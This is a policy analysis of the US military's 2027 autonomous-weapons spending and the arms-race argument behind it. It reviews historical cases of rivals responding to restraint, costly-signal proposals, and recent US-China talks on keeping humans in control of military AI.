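Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the preparations under the name Project Agincourt, set out a timetable in a memo of 30 November (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

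| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

Creating a combatant command of this kind requires a law. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass one, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could probably start much of the work that way, but a successor could withdraw powers borrowed from other offices more easily than powers granted by law.

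The Senate Armed Services Committee is sympathetic, and its bill includes a similar command, which would be the first new one since 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Committee staff expect the command to eventually hand the job of preparing unmanned forces to the services. Money is a larger obstacle, because the start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill that may not pass, as Myers (2026) noted in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*.

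West and Strasiser included "winning the cost exchange" in the command's mission. This standard is useful because it makes staff compare what each side spends, not only how many drones each has. But a command for one kind of weapon has an interest in answering every threat with that weapon. If mines or torpedoes were a cheaper way to stop an invasion fleet, the command's officers would have little reason to say so.

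### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet drones that fly with crewed fighters and carry missiles or sensors. The Heritage analysts report that the 2027 request includes $2.7 billion to fund the first group and start developing a second. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under Biden, promoted them as an affordable way to get enough aircraft to face China. He told planners to assume 1,000 aircraft, each costing perhaps a third as much as an F-35 fighter. The Department of War now lists unmanned aircraft in an air power budget that it says will help the country "pace our competitors".

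The first two designs, from General Atomics and Anduril, flew in the second half of 2025. Earlier tests are better evidence about the software. In 2023 an AI program flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. Safety pilots were aboard the modified jet, and officials said the pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, but did not announce who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which suggests that frequent testing and fast development can go together.

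These trials showed that software can manoeuvre a jet safely close to another aircraft. In a war over the Pacific, the software would also have to find targets, tell friends from enemies and keep working under Chinese jamming. The aircraft would need bases that survive missile attacks. Each aircraft costs roughly $30 million, which is cheap compared with an F-35 but much too expensive to lose as freely as LUCAS.

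### Autonomy in Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, would get $17.9 billion. The Department of the Air Force (2026) told House appropriators that the Space Force would work to develop and field interceptors in space. The shield clearly needs autonomy, because Michael's 90-second limit for hitting a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves people very little time to choose a target.

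The harder problem is the number of interceptors needed. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so only a few are near a launch site at any moment. If, hypothetically, one in 200 were close enough, stopping ten missiles fired together would take 2,000 interceptors, and the United States would need 200 more for each missile China added. Better software would not remove this problem.

Michael told senators that the main demonstration would be in the summer of 2028. Until then, the best public test record is that of the older ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, which have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. Those tests were scripted, and a real attacker would try to surprise the defence.

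### What the Pentagon gave up

The 2027 request would cut the Pentagon's basic research from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion and its applied research from $7.9 billion to $6.1 billion. The department says it moved $1.5 billion away from research that was performing badly or not specific to defence, and that one-time money in 2026 had let it start some work early. These reasons justify part of the fall, but the department could have avoided the $0.3 billion cut to basic research for a sum equal to less than 1 per cent of the DAWG request.

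Chris Manning, an Army research official, told the May hearing that the Army had reduced basic research and increased applied research. The Army requested $2.77 billion in total for science, 11 per cent more than it requested for 2026 but about 30 per cent less than the more than $4 billion Congress provided for that year. Manning said the Army also "took risk" in autonomy because it expected to use what companies were developing. Janet Wolfson, of the Air Force, said the Air Force had accepted some near-term risk in AI for collaborative platforms. Both services were therefore holding back on some of their own autonomy research while the department asked for tens of billions to buy autonomous systems.

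Companies may well do this research better, but they have less reason to study problems that only armed forces face, such as how a group of drones should behave when an enemy sends it false signals.

Laboratory buildings also lost out. Wolfson explained that nearer needs come first because laboratories mostly serve "the next fight or the fight after that". Dave Tremper of the Navy and Manning both mentioned barracks, family housing and child care as competing needs. None of them blamed AI, and it would be wrong to say that drones took the laboratories' money. But the Navy's list of unfunded laboratories includes one for electronic and cyber countermeasures, which are very important for stopping drones.

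Munitions are a larger and more urgent competing expense. American forces fired about 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran, and the Heritage analysts calculate that at current rates the Navy will not replace them until the 2028 budget. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA One Pager* describes US stockpiles as depleted. The department asked for $52.9 billion for critical munitions, nearly the same amount as for its drone plan, and its budget slides show 3,648 more Patriot and THAAD interceptors than in 2026.

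On paper, the department did not choose between missiles and autonomy, but it would have to if Congress provided only the $60 billion of one-time defence money in the summer's budget resolutions. Cheap drones can do some of the work of missiles, and factories can usually make them sooner. But a Tomahawk carries a 1,000-pound warhead, far more than a LUCAS drone can, and no attack drone can replace a Patriot against an incoming ballistic missile.

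### The case for autonomy without a race

The best case for buying large numbers of autonomous systems comes from the war in Ukraine and does not depend on China. By most estimates, drones now cause the majority of casualties there. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is more likely to hit. A weapon that costs a few thousand dollars can destroy a tank worth millions while its pilot stays miles from the front. Any army that might fight on land has reason to want such weapons, and to want many of them because it will lose them quickly.

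The war with Iran strengthened the case for uncrewed systems. The Marine Corps had ordered 6,000 one-way attack drones, and American forces used many of them against Iran, saving more expensive missiles for targets that needed them. There were also mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and Michael said the war had made the department want autonomous systems that find and destroy mines. The Navy is retiring its old minesweepers, and a robot can search a minefield without putting a crew at risk.

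The wars in Ukraine and Iran support buying many drones of certain kinds, but they do not establish that $54.6 billion is the right amount. Most drones in Ukraine fly short distances over land, whereas a war over Taiwan would involve long flights over water. The Heritage analysts also point out that crewed aircraft performed very well over Iran and that infantry, tanks and artillery remain essential in Ukraine. They warn Congress not to pay for unmanned systems by ordering fewer crewed warships.

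Some of the planned purchases would hardly change if the race claim were false. Even if China were developing military AI slowly and would go no faster while the United States waited, it would still have its missiles, its navy and its claim to Taiwan. American forces would still need to be able to sink an invasion fleet.

| Purchase | What would change if there were no race |
|---|---|
| Defences against drones | Very little, since Russia, Iran and armed groups already use drones |
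| Mine-hunting robots | Nothing |
| Replacement missiles and interceptors | Very little, since the Iran war emptied the stocks |
| Long-range attack drones | Small batches first, with large orders after realistic trials |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | Larger orders only after tests against jamming |
| Interceptors in space | Large orders only after the 2028 demonstration |
| AutoWarCom | No need to open by October 2027 |

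The arms-race argument most affects when the defence department buys weapons and how many it buys before testing them. A legislator who doubts the argument could fund base defences and munitions in full this year and release the money for long-range drones in stages, as each design passes its trials.

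## How rivals have responded to build-ups and to restraint

Paying for long-range drones in stages is a mild form of restraint, and opponents will object that China would use the time to get ahead. They assume that China will build the same weapons whatever the United States does. Nobody can observe what China would have built in recent years if the American budget had been smaller, so the available evidence is how China has reacted to American technology and what rivals did when the United States gave something up.

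### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

The Chinese military's best-documented reaction to foreign AI was to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and Ke Jie, China's best player, in May 2017. Elsa Kania (2017) reports in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that Lee's defeat led the PLA to hold high-level seminars. PLA strategists thought the match showed that AI could do the kind of analysis and planning commanders do in war. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the military's science and technology commission, expected AI to change how the PLA organised, equipped and used its units.

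Go is an easy test by military standards, because both players see the whole board and neither can jam the other's view. Even so, the match influenced people well beyond the armed forces. A Hoover Institution study traces China's decision to give AI strong state support partly to worries about Western superiority after AlphaGo. In its national AI plan of July 2017, the government aimed to build an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. The White House had published its own AI strategy between the match and the plan, so AlphaGo was probably one of several causes.

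AlphaGo came from a Google-owned laboratory in London and the Pentagon had no part in it, but Chinese military researchers still connected it with American state power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote a finding that these researchers saw private companies' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities". If so, cutting DAWG's budget would remove only part of what China reacts to, because American companies would keep releasing better models.

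There is much less public evidence of a Chinese response to particular American weapons programmes. No Chinese document seems to tie a purchase to Replicator or to the 2027 budget request. A response to the request may need more time, since China adopted its 2026–2030 five-year plan in March, a month before the request came out.

According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), the PLA calls the American military its "powerful adversary" and measures itself against it. But PLA officers would study the world's strongest armed forces whatever the US spent. CSET reviewed 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which PLA officers, defence engineers and academics discussed China's own difficulties in developing and fielding military AI.

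### China's version of the argument

Chinese officials make much the same argument about the United States. China's 2019 defence white paper accused Washington of adding to its nuclear, space, cyber and missile-defence forces and of undermining strategic stability. It warned that China faced "risks from technology surprise and growing technological generation gap".

According to Kania, some PLA thinkers expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. Keeping people in the loop could then become a liability. Emil Michael used the same reasoning for his space interceptor.

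When Trump presented plans for the Golden Dome missile shield in May 2025, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of seeking absolute security for itself at other countries' expense and said the project would fuel an arms race. Beijing worries that a shield able to stop most Chinese missiles would make it safer for the United States to attack first. China's cheapest response is to build more missiles, which American officials then cite as a reason for the shield.

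Trump said that China had offered to stop its nuclear build-up if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Only Trump has described this offer, and he said such a cut would be hard for him to make. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, so the cut would leave about 1,700, well over twice the 600 or so that outside analysts estimated China had in 2025. If Trump's account is accurate, China's build-up depends at least partly on American forces.

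China has also proposed limits that would barely restrict it. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they start and that learn by themselves in ways people do not expect. The proposal would still have allowed countries to develop them. In a more encouraging sign, Kania wrote for Brookings (2020) that Chinese military scientists were beginning to debate safety, law and ethics, though she also warned that the PLA might rush unreliable weapons into service to gain an advantage.

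### Reaction and domestic causes

China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent each year from 2023 to 2025, and by 7.0 per cent in 2026. Trump announced his goal of a $1.5 trillion defence budget in January 2026, two months before China published its 2026 figure. Growth this steady looks more like a long-term plan than a yearly response to Washington. But China could hide a response outside the official budget, or spend the same money on different weapons. Its 2027 budget, due in March, will be the first that officials have prepared since the full American request.

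Taiwan is the hardest cause to classify. China's claim to the island has nothing to do with American AI, and an invasion would need landing ships even if the United States had no drones. But China also has to plan for American intervention. In 1996, after China fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The PLA then invested heavily in missiles that could sink such ships. A smaller American fleet would make those missiles less necessary but also make an invasion easier.

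The Communist Party's goals and China's industry also push the country toward a build-up. Xi Jinping wants a world-class military by mid-century, and he would still want one if the United States cut its spending. After the 2017 plan set a target for the AI industry, local governments and companies had their own reasons to start AI projects, much as members of Congress have reasons to want drone factories.

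The chip trade has provided a small test of whether American policy changes China's plans. In May, Michael told senators that letting China buy older American chips would give it less reason to build its own. Six months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own industry (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind.

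So far, Michael's prediction looks wrong, and China seems to be following its own plan. But its determination to make chips at home is partly a reaction to the export controls that the United States imposed in 2022. An offer to resume sales may come too late once a country has learned not to depend on a rival.

### Statistical tests of arms-race models

Economists and political scientists have tried for decades to measure how rivals react to each other's build-ups, mostly using figures on military spending. In a typical test, a researcher uses two countries' yearly budgets to estimate how much the first country's spending changes after the second's rises, allowing for the first country's own previous spending. These tests estimate the reaction terms in Richardson's equations.

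The results differ between pairs of countries. Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith found a pattern that fitted Richardson's model for India and Pakistan, but little sign of one for Greece and Turkey. Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward (1981) examined the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and found that domestic politics and economics explained spending better than the rivals' budgets did. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler compared many countries and found that governments tend to spend more when their neighbours do.

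One reason for the disagreement is that budgets often grow together by coincidence. If one country's spending rises by 5 per cent a year and another's by 7 per cent, the two series will be almost perfectly correlated after thirty years, even if neither government ever responded to the other's budget. Researchers therefore test for cointegration, which is whether two series return to a stable relationship after they diverge. The test needs many observations, but the Cold War provides only about 45 yearly budgets for each country.

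Military spending figures are often unreliable. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, mainly because it had overestimated how efficient Soviet arms factories were. The Soviet Union had no more weapons than before, but testing an arms-race model with the new estimate would give a different result. Budget totals also don't show reactions that cost little, such as moving money from tanks to submarines. And a government may respond to a weapon its rival has only announced, so the reaction can appear in the figures before its cause.

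Other researchers have studied whether arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace (1979) looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Paul Diehl repeated the study with a different measure of arms races and without splitting world wars into separate wars between pairs of countries. Only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war by his count, so most of Wallace's result came from how he had counted.

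None of this work supports a confident claim about whether China will ignore American restraint or copy it. The estimates also come from total budgets, so they would not show a country moving billions into AI while keeping its total unchanged.

### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons, including the stockpile, and limited research to defence, though no treaty required him to. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

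The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. This is the best historical example for people who say that rivals will not hold back. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States was cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret weapons work through double agents.

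The Soviet Union gained a large biological arsenal that it never used in war, and its programme caused a deadly accident at Sverdlovsk. The United States lost little, because it could still have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and it gained a treaty that most countries appear to have obeyed. But the treaty provided for no inspections, and American intelligence failed to discover the size of the Soviet programme for well over a decade.

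### Missile defences, 1972

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up nationwide missile defences, and from 1974 each could keep one site with up to 100 interceptors. Negotiators feared that a defence would lead the other side to build more missiles to overwhelm it. Many American scientists also doubted that the interceptors would work.

The Soviet Union kept its one permitted missile-defence site, around Moscow, but broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. It admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. Limiting missile defences did not lead the Soviet Union or the United States to limit offensive weapons, and both kept adding nuclear warheads by putting several on each missile.

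The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty saved the United States and the Soviet Union the cost of a race to build missile defences. The United States gave up little it wanted to keep, since the House of Representatives voted to close the only American site the day after it became fully operational in 1975. Verification worked well because radars and interceptor sites are big and take years to build. An American satellite found the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it was finished. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer. He may have wanted them anyway, but some were clearly designed to get past missile defences.

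### Nuclear tests, 1992

In 1992 Congress halted American nuclear tests for nine months, and later presidents extended the halt. The Cold War had ended, Russia and France had already stopped testing, and supporters hoped a halt would help keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

Russia did not resume nuclear testing after the American halt. China carried out seven more tests between October 1993 and July 1996, then stopped and signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests. An observer would have judged the American decision a failure after two years but a success after five. China may have planned to stop once it had finished testing its newest designs, in which case the American halt influenced it less than the dates suggest.

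The limit suited the United States, which had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests by the time the halt began, while China had carried out 38. American laboratories could use data from those tests, along with supercomputers, to maintain their weapons without new explosions. Seismometers around the world can detect all but the smallest underground tests, which remain a source of dispute. The Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed testing.

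### Blinding lasers, 1995

A protocol of October 1995 bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser at the time, and the Pentagon cancelled it that month. The Red Cross and human rights groups had campaigned against such weapons as needlessly cruel. Generals also worried that portable lasers would soon be cheap enough for anyone to point at American pilots.

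China was ahead of the United States in marketing laser weapons. Earlier in 1995, its state arms company Norinco had been offering a portable laser that could damage eyes two miles away. China joined the protocol on blinding laser weapons in 1998, eleven years before the United States, and reportedly stopped making the laser around 2000.

The protocol banning blinding laser weapons protected soldiers everywhere, and no army lost a weapon it depended on. The protocol has no inspectors, but widespread use of these lasers would leave hundreds of people with similar eye injuries, which doctors would recognise. Lasers that dazzle temporarily are still allowed. In 2018 the Pentagon said a laser from China's base in Djibouti had injured the eyes of two American airmen. China denied this.

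The ban on blinding lasers is probably the closest of the five cases to a limit on autonomous weapons, because governments banned the weapon before any army had used it widely. But autonomy could improve almost every weapon an army owns, while a blinding laser could do little that a rifle couldn't.

### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In April 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, but it did not give up the missiles. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

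More than thirty countries made the same promise, but Russia and China did not, and both voted against a UN resolution supporting it. Neither carried out another destructive test of this kind in the next three years. That is weak evidence of restraint, because China had not carried one out since 2007. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which the promise would not have covered.

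The United States has more satellites than any other country, so it has the most to lose from debris. It also showed in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, which made another test less valuable. Verification is easy because radars track the debris and an explosion in orbit is impossible to hide.

### How the choice of cases could mislead

The number of these cases that ended well is weak evidence of how rivals respond to restraint. Historians remember dramatic promises and betrayals, while a weapon that two countries quietly decided not to build leaves hardly any record. The United States also usually gave up things it valued little, such as an unreliable weapon or another test when it had already carried out a thousand. A rival might respond very differently to a government that gave up its best weapon.

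Rivals have sometimes matched restraint and sometimes not, so a writer can support either view by choosing which cases to cite. In 1906 Britain cut its battleship programme, partly to encourage an agreement on naval arms, and in 1908 Germany sped up its own building. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and waited 18 months for the United States to do the same, but it kept testing. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most of America's short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

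It is also hard to know what the Soviet Union would have done without the American decision. Its biological weapons programme began in the 1920s and might have grown even if Nixon had kept the American weapons.

None of the five cases concerns software, which is much harder to check than a radar or a nuclear test. Military AI most resembles biological weapons in how hard it is to check.

### Costly signals

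A state that holds back usually wants its rival to believe that it has no plans to attack. Promises alone won't convince the rival, because an aggressive state would make the same ones. The state has to take a step that would require an aggressive state to give up too much.

Suppose being believed peaceful is worth 5 points to a peaceful state and 8 to an aggressive one, which can more easily attack a rival that has relaxed. Each state takes a step to reassure its rival only if it loses fewer points by taking the step than it gains by being believed.

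| Step | Cost to a peaceful state | Cost to an aggressive state | Who would take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a public promise | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Burning some money | 4 | 4 | Both |
| Burning more money | 6 | 6 | Only the aggressive state |
| Scrapping its landing ships | 2 | 10 | Only the peaceful state |

Taking an expensive step is not enough to show that a state is peaceful. If the step is equally expensive for a peaceful state and for one planning an invasion, making it more expensive deters the peaceful state first. Scrapping landing ships works as a signal of peaceful intent because only a state that plans an invasion needs them.

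Real signals are less clear. If a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and an aggressive state would take the last step one time in four to deceive the rival, seeing the step should raise the rival's estimate that the state is peaceful from 50 to 80 per cent. In the assurance game, a change of that size could make restraint the better choice.

Gorbachev gave a signal of this kind in December 1988, when he announced the withdrawal of 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, along with units trained and equipped to cross rivers under fire. These forces mattered far more for a surprise attack on NATO than for defending Soviet territory.

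By the same logic, the Pentagon would send China a mildly reassuring signal if it bought base defences before long-range attack drones. The signal would be only mild because a base in Japan that survives a drone attack can still launch aircraft against China.

### Proposals for showing restraint

Patell and Guest apply this theory to an extreme case, in which the United States might build AI so powerful that other countries fear for their survival and consider attacking first. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten a rival's existence even after gaining the power to do so. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other ways of preventing such a war, not that it is the best one.

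They consider simple spending a poor signal because an aggressive country on its way to dominance gains most from keeping its rivals calm. Two other problems weaken even good signals. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. The people in charge may also change, or change their minds once dominance is within reach.

Their proposals range from ordinary diplomacy to technology that does not exist yet.

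| Proposal | What it would cost the United States | Patell and Guest's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks and public promises | Some reputation if it broke them | Voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary |
| Telling AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Refusals of some requests | Developers cannot yet make models obey reliably |
| Chips that block dangerous capabilities | Perhaps several years of development | General research could still lead to new weapons |
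| More control by Congress over first strikes and secret programmes | Less freedom for the president | New rules could suggest that new weapons are close |
| Computer chips held in another country as a deposit | Loss of the chips if it attacked | A powerful aggressor could do without them or seize them |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Giving up first strikes with those weapons | The technology is speculative |

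The deposit is the cleverest of these, because only an aggressive country would expect to lose it. The United States could keep using the chips remotely and would forfeit them only if it attacked. But a deposit large enough to deter a country from seizing world dominance would probably be too large for Congress to accept.

Patell and Guest also suggest that the Pentagon could use its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, as a signal, but they warn that rivals might take any revision as a sign of new US AI capabilities. The same risk applies to the revision Trump ordered in June, especially if the Pentagon changes the rules without explaining why.

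They conclude that restraint would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and want to use it, but that a little reassurance might keep a rival from attacking if it doubted either point. They recommend combining several measures because no single one would be enough.

Some of their doubts apply less to ordinary military AI. The United States would still need allies, trade and a good reputation if it had a better drone swarm, so breaking a promise would still hurt it. A rival could also copy or counter the swarm within a few years, so it would not need a permanent guarantee. But software is just as hard to check in a drone as in a larger system, so a Chinese general would have little reason to believe that an American weapon can fire only in self-defence.

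### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted making a public declaration until then. The United States had restricted AI in nuclear launch decisions through a presidential memorandum a month earlier.

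One country accepted a limit and its rival then joined, which is the sequence supporters of restraint hope for. But both countries probably gave up little by making the promise, since neither leader wants to let a computer start a nuclear war. The promise included no way to check that either country was keeping it, and AI could still influence a launch by giving a leader a false warning.

According to the Arms Control Association, China and the United States last held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China chose not to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2026, both countries declined to join 35 others in endorsing a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain.

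At a summit in Beijing that May, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former American officials thought the talks would be useful even without an agreement, because Washington could learn from them about China's progress and weaknesses.

Xi then visited Washington in September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

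The most relevant promise came when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described it first as meaning that people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then as meaning that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

Under the first version, neither Michael's space interceptor nor a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could choose its own targets. The second version would allow both weapons, along with a swarm that picks its own targets after a general has ordered the attack. It would require little change from either country, because generals and political leaders already decide when to start major operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the promise will work.

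Bessent said in the same interview that competition would not affect the agreement and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He evidently saw no conflict between competing with China and accepting a limit on how both countries use AI. Trump was more sceptical of rules in general. At the Shenzhen talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The PLA's purchases are a better guide to China's intentions than Xi's statement, which required him to give up little.

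Trump and Xi also met Putin in Shenzhen, and the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps to limit weapons. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The omission could be an opening for arms control, or the speech may just have been short.

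The channel for AI incidents may be the most useful result so far, because neither side has to trust the other's software to use it. If a fault sent an American drone towards a Chinese ship, a quick message could stop the crew from treating it as an attack. But the channel would help only if someone in Beijing answered, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.
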